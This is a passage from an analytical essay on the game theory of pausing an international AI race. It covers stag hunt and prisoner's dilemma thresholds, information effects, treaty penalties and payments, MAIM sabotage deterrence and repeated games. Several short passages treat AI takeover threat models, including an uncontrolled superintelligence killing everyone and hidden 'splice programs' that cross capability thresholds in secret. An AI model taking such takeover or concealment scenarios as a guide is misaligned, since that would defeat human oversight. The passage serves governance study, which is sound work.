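C ≥ k(1 − e^(−B))Q/(1 − s) − 1

A state whose rival races prefers to pause if

C ≥ sk(e^B − 1)Q/(1 − s) − 1

Each state has its own Q, so the two formulas give four thresholds. In the winner-takes-all case with k = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5. At parity, Q is one half for both states. The first formula then gives 1.59, which is the threshold of about 1.6 mentioned earlier for keeping a mutual pause. The second gives about 8.9, above which each state pauses even if its rival races.

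On the same scale, where winning safely counts as 1 and losing safely as 0, the base model's payoffs of 10, −10 and −90 become 1, 0 and −4. C is then 4, which is high enough for two equal states to keep a pause but too low for either to pause alone.

A lead of 0.2 separates the two states' interests. The next table shows their payoffs when C is 2, with the leader's first:

| C = 2, lead of 0.2 | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
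|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Leader races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The leader does better to pause whatever the laggard does. If it pauses while the laggard races, its chance of winning falls from 88 to 62 percent, but a win by the leader is now safe, and the overall risk of catastrophe falls from 15 to less than 6 percent. The laggard does better to race whatever the leader does. Racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, which outweighs the added risk when C is 2. With this lead, the leader pauses and the laggard races whenever C is between about 1.35 and 3.56.

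### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues sort these results into four worlds, according to which pairs of choices are equilibria.

| World | Equilibria | C at parity | C with a lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.59 | Below 1.35 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | 1.59 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | 1.35 to 3.56 |
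| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.56 |

Trust is another name for the stag hunt, and Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma. Safe Harmony is broader than harmony as defined earlier, because the laggard doesn't have to be willing to pause alone. With a lead of 0.2 and C at 4, the laggard would race if the leader raced. But the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard prefers to pause when the leader does. The lead helps in this example because the two states no longer have to trust each other.

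With these values, a mutual race is hardest to avoid when one state is slightly ahead, although Roussel and colleagues say that Preemption dominates near parity. At parity, a C of 2 is enough for a pause to hold. With a lead of 0.1, the laggard breaks a pause unless C is at least 2.8, and the leader won't pause against a racing laggard unless C is above 4.3. The worst case is a lead of about 0.13, where both race unless C is above 3.1.

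A smaller prize or more luck lowers every threshold. If k falls from 1 to 0.7, two equal states can sustain a pause once C reaches 0.81, and each would pause alone once C reaches 5.9. If σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2 instead, these thresholds are 0.76 and 2.2. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven notes that the race for the atomic bomb had a clear finish line, a weapon whose power could be tested, whereas nobody can say exactly where superintelligence begins. That would be a reason to expect a fairly high σ.

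### The fixed 15 percent risk

The model holds the risk from racing at 15 percent and varies only the harm. To justify the figure, Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent, and that an older survey of researchers gave a 31 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Fifteen percent lies between the two, but they measure different things. Neither is an estimate of what the model requires, which is the extra risk from racing compared with developing the same technology more carefully.

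In the formulas, 1 − s measures both the danger of racing and the speed a state gains by racing, so a more dangerous race is automatically a faster one. The next table varies the risk for two equal states and keeps k at 1 and σ at 0.1.

| Risk from racing | Racer's chance of beating a pausing rival | Mutual pause is an equilibrium from C = | Pausing alone is best from C = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
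| 15% | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 95% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

As the risk rises from 5 to 30 percent, a mutual pause becomes easier to keep. But a state needs a much larger C before it will pause alone, because the added risk comes with added speed. If the risk doubled from 15 to 30 percent and the speed advantage stayed the same, a state would pause alone once C reached about 3.1. The case for pausing alone therefore depends heavily on how much lead a state gains by accepting more risk, and there is no obvious reason why 15 percentage points of risk should give it exactly 0.15 of a lead.

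In this model, a full-safety pause also carries no risk, even though it ends with somebody building a superintelligence. If a slower programme could not be perfectly safe, this kind of pause would be worth less than the model implies. The model also ends the race when one state wins. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that in reality the loser might go on to build its own AI and add to the danger.

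### Should the country that is behind stop first?

In the Subversion world, the laggard is the obstacle to a pause. *Pause from behind*, an online essay, argues that the laggard should stop first, which it calls "losing heroically". If the laggard can't win, it can at least try to lose to a leader that has taken the time to make its AI safe. Once the laggard has stopped, the leader can stop as well.

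The argument requires four things to be true of the laggard's situation:

- It cannot catch up while both countries keep their present speeds.
- The leader will not slow down out of caution by enough for the laggard to overtake it.
- The laggard would rather survive under a victorious leader than have an AI take over.
- The first country to reach a critical level of capability will control the world, so coming second brings no prize worth racing for.

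The leader then has a reason to pause in response if three more conditions are met. It must be able to tell if the laggard starts again, and it must be certain to stay ahead if it restarts when the laggard does. Finally, no new technical approach that would let the laggard catch up can appear during the pause.

If all this is true, the laggard can have reason to pause without expecting the leader to stop. Suppose p is 20 percent and the laggard is certain to lose, so its expected payoff is −26 whether it races or not. If it sees a 50 percent chance that the leader will respond to its pause with one that halves the risk, pausing lowers the average risk to 15 percent and raises the laggard's payoff to −22. The essay adds that the laggard doesn't have to think the risk is high, since any reduction is better than none.

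That last claim is true only when the laggard has no chance of winning. Otherwise, its beliefs about risk also matter. If it has a 5 percent chance of winning, it gives up 0.8 by stopping, so it must expect its pause to lower the risk by at least one percentage point. With a 20 percent chance, it needs a reduction of four points. A laggard that put the whole risk at 1 percent would keep racing for a 5 percent chance of victory, because even eliminating the risk would not make up for losing that chance.

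The laggard behaves differently in the model by Roussel and colleagues because the leader there commits to a pause and can't respond, so racing improves the laggard's chance of winning. In *Pause from behind*, the leader watches the laggard and restarts as soon as it does, so racing gains the laggard nothing. The disagreement is largely about whether a leader could notice a restart in time.

Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Racing to Ruin* supports stopping first under similar conditions. Only the most advanced developer's work creates risk in the model, so a firm that stops while its rival continues does not reduce the danger. At high levels of risk, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. But if each sees immediately when the other stops, and the technology is so dangerous that a firm would not want to go further once its rival had stopped, the first to stop can be confident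 that the other will follow, so neither has to be willing to stay stopped alone.

In two other models, a weak laggard might hold back. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, uses a risky technology only if it catches up. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Whether the pact can prevent a race depends on the gap between leader and laggard.

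*Pause from behind* acknowledges that its conditions are hard to meet. A laggard close behind might overtake the leader by luck. If AI improves slowly and favours defence, a second-best superintelligence could be very valuable, so the laggard would have a reason to continue. A laggard that considered the leader evil enough might prefer an AI takeover to the leader's victory. And the leader might discover during its pause that the technology was more dangerous than it had thought, and might then hesitate to restart even if the laggard did.

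Trying to create these conditions could also backfire. The leader's surest way to make the laggard's position hopeless is to race harder, which makes the world more dangerous if the laggard then refuses to stop. The author therefore recommends the strategy only if the laggard's position is already hopeless. That situation would also carry a very high risk of one country ending up with too much power.

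*Pause from behind* mostly withdrew this argument in an edit of 24 May 2026, because AI might not improve smoothly enough for the leader and the laggard to respond to each other in this way, and because a short pause seemed far too little to solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence. The second reason is more damaging, because the laggard gives up its chance of winning in exchange for whatever safety the leader's pause provides. If a pause of a few months reduces the risk by only a fraction of a percentage point, a laggard with any real hope of winning will race.

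A reader of the essay objected that a superintelligence would be a new player with its own interests and would not belong to the country that built it. The author replied that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone quickly, leaving no further game to model. The reader thought many other outcomes were possible. If so, a single value for D is too crude, and a laggard might fear some uncontrolled AIs less than the leader's victory.

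### When knowing more about a rival raises the danger

The analysis so far has assumed that both countries know which of them is ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; journal article 2016), the first well-known model of an AI race, suggests that they might be safer if they didn't. In the model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

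A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams, so at an enmity of 1 it is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than recklessness in deciding who wins.

The formulas for two teams give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
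|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and his co-authors called this "the curse of too much information". A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak, so when the winner is careless, both teams were usually weak. When the teams know both capabilities, the leader cuts corners whenever its rival is close behind, however strong the two are. If skill matters a lot, two close rivals are more common than two weak ones, so openness is more dangerous. The lower row of the table shows that openness can also be safer. In both rows, teams are safest when they know neither capability, not even their own.

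Knowing how advanced a rival's AI is differs from knowing the rival's beliefs about the risk, which can help two worried countries to pause. A country might want its rival to know that it is frightened without revealing how advanced its own AI is.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the older model, in which the highest score always wins. The amount of luck depends on a parameter m, called decisiveness. When m is low, the weaker side often wins, and when m is very high, the smallest advantage decides the race. This parameter plays the same role as 1/σ in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

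With luck included, the curse applies only to decisive races. In the main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, openness about capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy when m is above 6, and less dangerous when m is below 6. In a close race, states are tempted to cut corners because a small advantage might be enough to win. That temptation fades quickly as luck becomes more important, and both sides become more careful. Under secrecy, the danger comes mainly from states that think they are weak, and they change their behaviour more slowly as the role of luck grows. Knowing nothing is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own capability.

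Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping that the United States would give up. They did not prove their claims, so the American government knew only that its rival might be far ahead, and it built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. In contrast, the launch of Sputnik publicly proved that the two countries were close, and the Americans hurried to launch their own satellite. Both cases fit the model, but one example for each combination of secrecy and closeness is too few to test it.

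A race may also become more decisive as it nears its end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly well how long the work would take and spent heavily to speed it up. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat confidence in rapid progress as a sign that a race is decisive. By that measure, governments that expect superintelligence soon should be more careful about revealing how close they are to it. Inspectors supporting a pause might do better to confirm that a country had stopped than to publish how far it had got.

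Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's tests contribute to the danger, which makes both states in their model less careful and raises the risk. In the base model, danger from a second racer gives a country a reason to stay out. The results differ mainly because the models differ in how much worse a catastrophe is than losing. At the highest level of enmity in Emery-Xu's model, a state that loses the race gets 0 whether or not there is a disaster, so it gains nothing by making its rival's victory safer. In the base model, a country that loses gets −10 if the winner's AI is safe and −90 if there is a catastrophe, so avoiding a catastrophe is still worth 80 to it.

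## Can penalties or payments hold a less worried country to a pause?

A country that puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent would break a pause while its rival kept to it, and a worried rival that foresaw this would race too. One remedy is to persuade the less worried country that it underestimates the danger. Another is to change its payoffs by penalizing it for racing or paying it to pause.

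### Worried, tempted and unwilling countries

The right remedy depends on why the country would race. A tempted country prefers a mutual pause to a mutual race, but would cheat if it could do so unpunished. An unwilling country prefers the mutual race, perhaps because it sees little danger and would not mind coming second. The table compares both with a worried country, which keeps a pause as long as its rival does.

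| | Worried | Tempted | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and L | 20%, −10 | 5%, −10 | 2%, 0 |
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | −18 | −4.5 | 3.1 |
| Races alone | −10 | 5 | 8 |
| Game | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |

A tempted country should welcome enforcement, even against itself. Without it, no rival can trust its promise to pause, and its payoff is −4.5 instead of 0. An unwilling country would refuse an enforceable treaty because it would lose the 3.1 it expects from a mutual race. But it might sign an unenforceable one, hoping to race alone while its rival paused. A signature is therefore better evidence of a country's intentions if breaking the treaty has consequences.

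A commenter in an online debate about pausing sorted the players into the same three groups. They thought a global pause would be trivial if everyone saw a stag hunt and knew that the others did too. If some saw a prisoner's dilemma, the problem would be the technical one of preventing secret cheating, and anyone who saw a deadlock would need other incentives to negotiate at all. They also described the groups as a spectrum, which fits the base model. With the usual stakes, the temptation to race alone is worth 10 − 100p, which is 1 for a country that puts p at 9 percent and 5 for a country that puts it at 5 percent.

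### How large a penalty must be

To hold a tempted country to a pause, the expected penalty for racing alone, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught, must be at least 5. The penalty itself must then be at least 10 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and at least 50 if they catch one in ten, which is more than half as bad as a catastrophe. Inspectors also have to catch the violator before it gains a decisive military advantage, because after that it could ignore any penalty.

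Suppose the penalty applies only to a country that races alone, because the treaty collapses if both race. With an expected penalty of 5, the tempted country would pause only if it were certain that its rival would too, and even then it would be indifferent between pausing and racing. An expected penalty of 10 lowers the confidence it needs in its rival's pausing to 66 percent, and one of 15 lowers it to 49 percent. If the penalty applied even when both countries raced, anything above 9.5 would make pausing the tempted country's best choice whatever its rival did, but somebody would have to be willing to punish both countries at once.

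False accusations limit how large a penalty can be. Suppose inspectors catch half of all violations but also wrongly accuse a compliant country 10 percent of the time. The penalty needed to deter cheating then rises from 10 to 12.5, and a compliant country expects to lose 1.25. A tempted country would still sign, because it would lose 4.5 in a mutual race. If the rate of false accusations were above about 24 percent, a penalty large enough to deter cheating would make the treaty worse for that country than the race.

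The penalty also has to target the right behaviour. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competition between AI laboratories and considers the accord that AI companies reached with the White House in September 2026. The accord commits companies to safety controls but leaves them free to choose how much effort they put into research. In the model, it doesn't slow the race, although its audits can reduce the danger somewhat. Even if every laboratory complied equally, one that secretly moved ahead would still improve its chance of winning.

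### What it takes to bring in an unwilling country

A penalty alone can't persuade an unwilling country to sign a treaty, because the country can avoid the penalty by staying out. To sign, it needs a payment of at least 3.1, which would make a mutual pause as good for it as the mutual race it otherwise expects. Once it has signed, it needs an incentive of at least 8 to comply, because racing alone is worth 8 to it.

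A payment helps with compliance only if the country loses it by cheating. In this table, monitors always notice cheating:

| Offer to the unwilling country | It pauses | It races alone |
|---|---|---|
| No offer | 0 | 8 |
| 8, paid in advance | 8 | 16 |
| 8, paid only if it complies | 8 | 8 |
| 3.1, paid only if it complies, and a penalty of 4.9 for cheating | 3.1 | 3.1 |

An advance payment gets the country to sign but leaves its temptation to cheat at 8. A payment conditional on compliance removes that temptation, and it can be smaller if a penalty supplies the rest of the incentive. If monitors detected cheating only half the time, the payment and penalty would have to total 16.

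A country can also be unwilling to pause because it expects to win the race. In the earlier example, the leading country had an 80 percent chance of winning and a p of 5 percent, and a mutual race was worth 1.2 to it. That country would need a payment of 1.2 to sign and a total incentive of 5 to comply.

A mutual race would give the worried country −18, so it has reason to pay a lot for a pause, but paying makes its own commitment less stable. If it paid 8, a mutual pause would be worth −8 to it, only 2 better than the −10 it would get by racing alone. It would then need to be 80 percent confident that the other country would also pause, up from 44 percent without the payment. If it paid more than 10, it would prefer to break the pause itself, assuming it could then stop paying. Combining a payment of 3.1 with a penalty would be safer, because the worried country would need only 54 percent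 confidence.

This arithmetic assumes that a payment is worth the same to both sides, but the two countries' payoffs have no common unit. Sharing software or a medical discovery might take little from the giver and benefit the recipient a lot, so a payment in kind could make a bargain easier to reach.

Payments also give a tempted country a reason to pretend it doesn't want to sign. It would gain 4.5 from an enforceable treaty even without compensation, but it might hold out for payment. A worried country could first offer the treaty without payment, but a refusal might be a bluff. If the worried country still refused to pay, it would risk a race that neither country wanted.

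### Sharing the benefits of AI

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three ways a country can share the gains from AI: sharing resources such as computing power, giving others access to its AI systems, or handing over part of the profits. One motive is to encourage cooperation by making access depend on compliance with safety rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a related proposal by Trager and others, in which an international body would certify that states meet common standards, with trade as the incentive to comply.

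Many of these ideas are mainly for countries that are not at the forefront of AI, because a leading country has less need for someone else's models. A leading country might still want the larger market that sharing could open up, and it could lose that market by breaking a pause. Sharing on that condition works like the payment for compliance, because it makes a mutual pause more valuable without making a race more valuable.

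A promise to share the winnings of a race has a different effect. Suppose the winner gives the loser half of its gain of 10 and does it no harm, so W and L are both 5. A country then gets the same payoff whoever builds the AI:

| p | Races alone, no sharing | Both race, no sharing | Anyone races, equal sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | −1.8 | 3.1 |
| 5% | 5 | −4.5 | 0.25 |
| 8% | 2 | −7.2 | −2.6 |
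| 20% | −10 | −18 | −14 |

Sharing lowers the temptation to race alone in every row, but it also makes a mutual race more attractive. At 8 percent, the country would now keep a pause that it would have broken without sharing. At 20 percent, it now loses nothing by pausing while its rival races, so it no longer needs any confidence in its rival. At 2 percent, the country was already tempted to break a pause, but it still preferred a mutual pause to a mutual race. With sharing, it prefers the mutual race and would need a payment of 3.1 to sign.

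Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, propose something close to equal sharing. The United States and China would run a joint AI laboratory with equal control and equal shares of the profits. Goldstein and Salib compare the present contest to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might sensibly run, but two runners at the starting line would do better to cancel the race. The joint laboratory would remove much of the fear of losing. But it would have to stay at the forefront of AI to reassure each country that the other had no better system in secret, so it would not be a pause. The danger of losing control of AI would remain, although a laboratory with no rival to beat might take fewer risks.

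Sharing resources can also speed up development. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) builds on Tan's model and describes a regulator that arranges for laboratories to share computing power, data and discoveries. The regulator charges a fee for each deal and spends it on alignment research (work on keeping AI systems under control). If the fee is too low to offset the faster progress, the scheme increases the danger it was meant to reduce. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that open publication aligns each laboratory's incentives with coordination if every finding reaches every laboratory at once, because no laboratory can then gain a lead by rushing. Two governments with secret programmes would struggle to meet that condition.

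### Sabotage as a penalty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a much harsher penalty in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that threatens to dominate them, and they think the fear of sabotage could stop states from starting such projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could range from secretly interfering with training to bombing data centres. Hendrycks suggests fully automated AI research as a trigger, which would restrict states less than a pause because they could continue less advanced work.

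As precedents for this kind of sabotage, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War. It adds that a regime based on such threats would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it.

Unlike a fine, sabotage takes away what a country would gain by racing. Let c be the chance that a rival destroys a project in time, and K the owner's further loss if that happens. A tempted country then gets 5(1 − c) − cK by racing alone. If c is 50 percent, a K of 5 is enough to deter it, whereas a fine with the same chance of being imposed would have to be 10. But if the owner loses only the project, so that K is 0, sabotage can never deter it, because losing the project leaves it no worse off than pausing.

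Rehman and others at RAND raise this objection, arguing that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so a state may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the racing state would also have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and would face escalating attacks if it continued. In the model, these extra losses make K greater than 0. How large they need to be depends on how reliably the rival can stop the project.

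Unlike a treaty penalty, sabotage doesn't require the other country's consent. An unwilling country asks for 3.1 because it can fall back on a mutual race. If its rival could reliably stop it from racing, the unwilling country would lose that fallback and might agree to pause without compensation. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore expect threats to bring reluctant states into agreements.

### When both countries sabotage each other anyway

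A threat deters a country only if it can avoid the attack by pausing. In the first of Root's models, a one-shot game whose dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage, each country expects sabotage whatever it does, so it has no reason to pause. Unconditional sabotage can't enforce a pause for the same reason that a payment made in advance can't buy one.

Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes growing risks to both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

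An example with invented numbers shows how shared risk could have this effect. Suppose each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Sabotage is then dominant. Suppose also that each country's sabotage provokes hurried and secret work that adds two percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. With D at −90, each act of sabotage lowers both countries' payoffs by 1.8.

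| | Other cooperates | Other sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **Country cooperates** | 3 | −1.8 |
| **Country sabotages** | 2.2 | −2.6 |

Cooperation is now the best response, whichever choice the other country makes. This result depends on the assumption that sabotage makes a catastrophe more likely. If sabotage mainly stopped dangerous projects, the shared risk would be a reason to sabotage.

### Would a country carry out the threat?

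Attacking another power's data centres could start a war. Suppose a country discovers that its rival is racing and must either join the race or sabotage the rival's project. If sabotage always works and the only other danger is a war as bad as a catastrophe, the country prefers sabotage when the chance of war is below p. A worried country would therefore accept up to a 20 percent chance of war, and a tempted country only 5 percent. This makes the worried country's threat more believable, which helps because the tempted country is the one that needs deterring. But if sabotage worked only half the time and the race otherwise continued, the worried country would accept at most an 11 percent chance of war.

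*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives another reason why China might resort to sabotage. If the United States lost control of a superintelligence, that would be no better for China than American dominance, so China would have a motive whether or not it trusted American engineers. But according to the review, a small lead could grow quickly once AI automated AI research. The leader might then be able to interfere with its rival's projects first, and the rival's threat would no longer deter the leader.

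In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible even now. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced projects depend on fragile chip supply chains and on enormous data centres, which are hard to put underground. Stopping one such project would not require destroying a country's whole AI industry.

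The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project, because developers can restart training from a saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably hit only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In tabletop exercises, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides but stopped neither. Delay can still deter a tempted country if it lets the rival catch up. A violator that is caught then gets −4.5 instead of 5, so a 53 percent chance of being caught is enough. An unwilling country would still expect 3.1 from the resulting race, so delay alone would not deter it.

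### Red lines and escalation

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that a nuclear attack is an obvious trigger for retaliation, whereas progress towards automated AI research is gradual and a rival would have to judge it from outside. MIRI adds that a country could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a threat can work without an exact limit. For example, the United States has suggested that it might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test that threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja also think automated research would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, leaving time to act.

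However, an ambiguous limit makes a mistaken attack more likely, and one would be much worse than an undeserved fine. Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." *Against racing to AGI* adds that if projects became well protected against cyberattack and covert sabotage, only missile strikes would remain as a threat. Deterrence would be harder still if the winner's advantage were nearly permanent, as the Lowy Institute article expects. In the base model, when p is 5 percent, raising W from 10 to 100 would raise the expected penalty needed from 5 to 90.5.

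Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger of escalation comes from the race itself, because states would have the same motives to attack even without MAIM. This is a fair defence against critics who would leave the race unregulated, but it is weaker against those who want a treaty with inspections and trade penalties, because such a treaty would carry less risk of war.

Efforts to prevent attacks may also weaken the threat that holds a country back. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a paper by Karl Mueller on how to protect AI projects from attack. A country can harden its facilities, threaten retaliation or offer rewards, but retaliation is difficult if nobody knows who carried out a covert attack. This makes covert sabotage easier to use, though hardened facilities make it less likely to work.

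Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and that each make its own more resilient. This would leave a tempted country free to race, but he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without giving anyone sudden dominance. If he is right, W is smaller than Hendrycks and his co-authors assume, and countries have less reason to race.

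Hendrycks and Khoja see sabotage as a way to get to inspections and enforceable treaties, since wary rivals would not accept a halt unless they could detect and stop violations. MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't threaten to punish violations that it needs inspections to detect. It recommends earlier limits on chip production or large concentrations of computing power, which would be easier to monitor but would delay some of AI's benefits. If these limits let a rival stop 90 percent of violations instead of half, the loss needed to deter a tempted country would fall from 5 to about 0.6.

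## Can a pause last when moves are repeated and partly hidden?

Two countries that agreed to pause would have to decide every month whether to keep to the agreement. Each could respond if it caught the other cheating, which the single-choice game does not allow. But each would have many chances to cheat in secret.

### How repetition supports restraint

In the early nuclear arms race example, a country gets 0 if both refrain, 1 if it builds alone and −1 if both build. In a single round, building is the dominant strategy. Now suppose the game repeats and both countries follow a rule called grim trigger, under which each refrains until either country builds and then builds forever. A country that cheats gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round.

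Let δ be the value of a payoff in the next round as a share of its value now. The later losses then add up to δ/(1 − δ), so cheating doesn't pay if δ is at least one half. For any prisoner's dilemma, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − M)

The folk theorem generalizes this result. If a game has no known last round and the players care enough about the future, threats of punishment can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, and building in every round is still an equilibrium.

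A pause can hold in a game that will end, as long as neither country knows which round will be the last. If each round has a 10 percent chance of being the last, a perfectly patient country has a δ of 0.9, which is more than enough to sustain the pause in the example. Abraham and colleagues explain why a known last round is a problem. Nobody can punish a country afterwards for building in that round, so both build. Neither then has anything to lose by building in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. A pause with a fixed end date would have this weakness between two tempted countries. Two worried countries could still keep it, because neither would gain by racing alone, even in the last month.

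Grim trigger also lets a single false report end the pause permanently. If inspectors wrongly reported a violation in 2 percent of rounds, the pause would last only 50 rounds on average.

### The objection that superintelligence ends the game

The online essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* (2026) argues that threats of this kind can't work for AI. According to its author, a pause needs four things to be true:

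- The game continues indefinitely.
- Each country can verify that the other is complying.
- Pausing is a rational decision.
- Uncertainty favours caution.

The author thinks all four are false. The first fails because superintelligence is an "absorbing" state, one that ends the game for good. Nobody could punish the winner once it was capable enough to improve faster than anyone could follow, even if it wasn't all-powerful.

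A footnote in the essay says that the folk theorem requires some chance that the game never ends. This condition is too strict, since grim trigger works in a game that has a 10 percent chance of ending in each round, and such a game is sure to end eventually. The author accepts that the theorem can hold when the game ends at random, but points out that here a player chooses to end the game by winning it.

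If cheating ended the game at once, the countries would be back in the single-choice game, where a tempted country cheats but a worried one doesn't. The essay's claim that pausing is irrational "regardless of how dangerous they think superintelligence might be" therefore doesn't follow from the assumption that cheating ends the game.

A secret project also takes time, and the rival may discover it before it succeeds. If the rival then starts racing too, the cheater gets M instead of T, the same payoff as when sabotage only delays a project. A country gains nothing by cheating if the chance of discovery before the project is finished is at least (T − R)/(T − M), the same fraction as in the repeated game.

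| Belief of the tempted country, p | Chance of discovery that deters it | Per month, if the project takes a year | Per month, if it takes three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 22% | 2% | 8% |
| 5% | 53% | 6% | 22% |
| 2% | 82% | 13% | 43% |

These figures are minimums, because a cheater would probably have a head start in the race that followed. They show that deterrence is still possible even though the game ends, but that monitoring must be much better when projects are quick or countries are unworried.

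The essay's second argument is that such monitoring is impossible. Everyone would know about a nuclear strike within minutes, but a country could cross the decisive level of capability in secret. The author describes "splice programs", research that looks like ordinary AI or safety work until it crosses that level. Secret nuclear programmes leak evidence that accumulates over time, but the author thinks secret AI programmes leak almost none.

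A reader replied that a simple but painful way to verify a pause is for nobody to build very advanced chip factories or giant data centres. The author agreed that hardware is easier to check than software. But the danger depends on what an AI can do, not on how much computing power went into it. A software breakthrough might produce a dangerous system on permitted hardware, which is a serious difficulty for any treaty that limits only hardware.

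The third argument relies on minimax regret, a rule for making decisions when the probabilities are unknown. For each option, a country works out the most it could lose by not having chosen differently, then picks the option with the smallest such regret. In the essay, a country that pauses risks an enormous loss if its rival cheats and wins, while a country that cheats risks only sanctions or an attack, so a country following the rule would cheat.

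This calculation treats superintelligence as a prize and leaves out the possibility of catastrophe. With the base model's payoffs, which include catastrophe, the largest regret from pausing is 20, when the rival wins safely (−10) but the country would have won if it had raced (10). The largest regret from racing is 90, when the rival pauses and the country's own AI ruins both, so the rule favours pausing. If losing were as bad as a catastrophe, the largest regret from pausing would be 100 and the rule would favour racing again. The rule gives the same advice whether p is 0.1 percent or 50 percent, which is a good reason not to base a decision about a pause on it.

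The author acknowledged in the comments that the model assumes a positive prize, and that a possible catastrophe would turn the prize into a gamble. But they thought this made a pause harder to defend, because nobody could tell whether a rival was using its computers for safety research or for cheating.

The essay's last argument is that uncertainty about the rival should make a country less willing to pause. Hikers who aren't sure whether a slope will avalanche can sensibly wait, but a country that pauses could lose its sovereignty if its rival cheats. The author thinks a country would have to be almost certain that its rival wasn't cheating before it paused. In the base model, however, a country that puts p at 20 percent needs to be only 44 percent sure, and only countries just above the pause threshold need to be almost certain.

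The author adds that each secret advance makes the rest of the work easier, so the chance that a rival has started cheating rises with time. Countries that foresee this will cheat now. This argument resembles the one about a known last round and is strongest if monitoring doesn't improve during the pause.

The reader who suggested limiting hardware also questioned the assumption that the danger stays the same. As researchers learn how to control AI, the risk falls, so a country that cheats early builds a more dangerous system than one that waits. The author doubted that a pause would settle the matter, because some people would read the same evidence as a sign of safety and others as a sign of danger.

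Successful safety research during a pause would bring back the original problem. If it lowered both countries' p from 20 to 5 percent, each country would want to restart before the other once p fell below 10 percent, even though a mutual race at 9 percent would still be worth −8.1 to each. The countries would therefore need to agree on how the pause would end while they both still wanted to keep it.

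### Rounds of investment before AGI arrives

In each round of RAND's repeated game, two countries choose between the baseline pace and the accelerated one. With probability h, AGI arrives, the game ends and the countries get the payoffs of RAND's one-shot game. Otherwise, they collect that round's returns from ordinary AI and play again.

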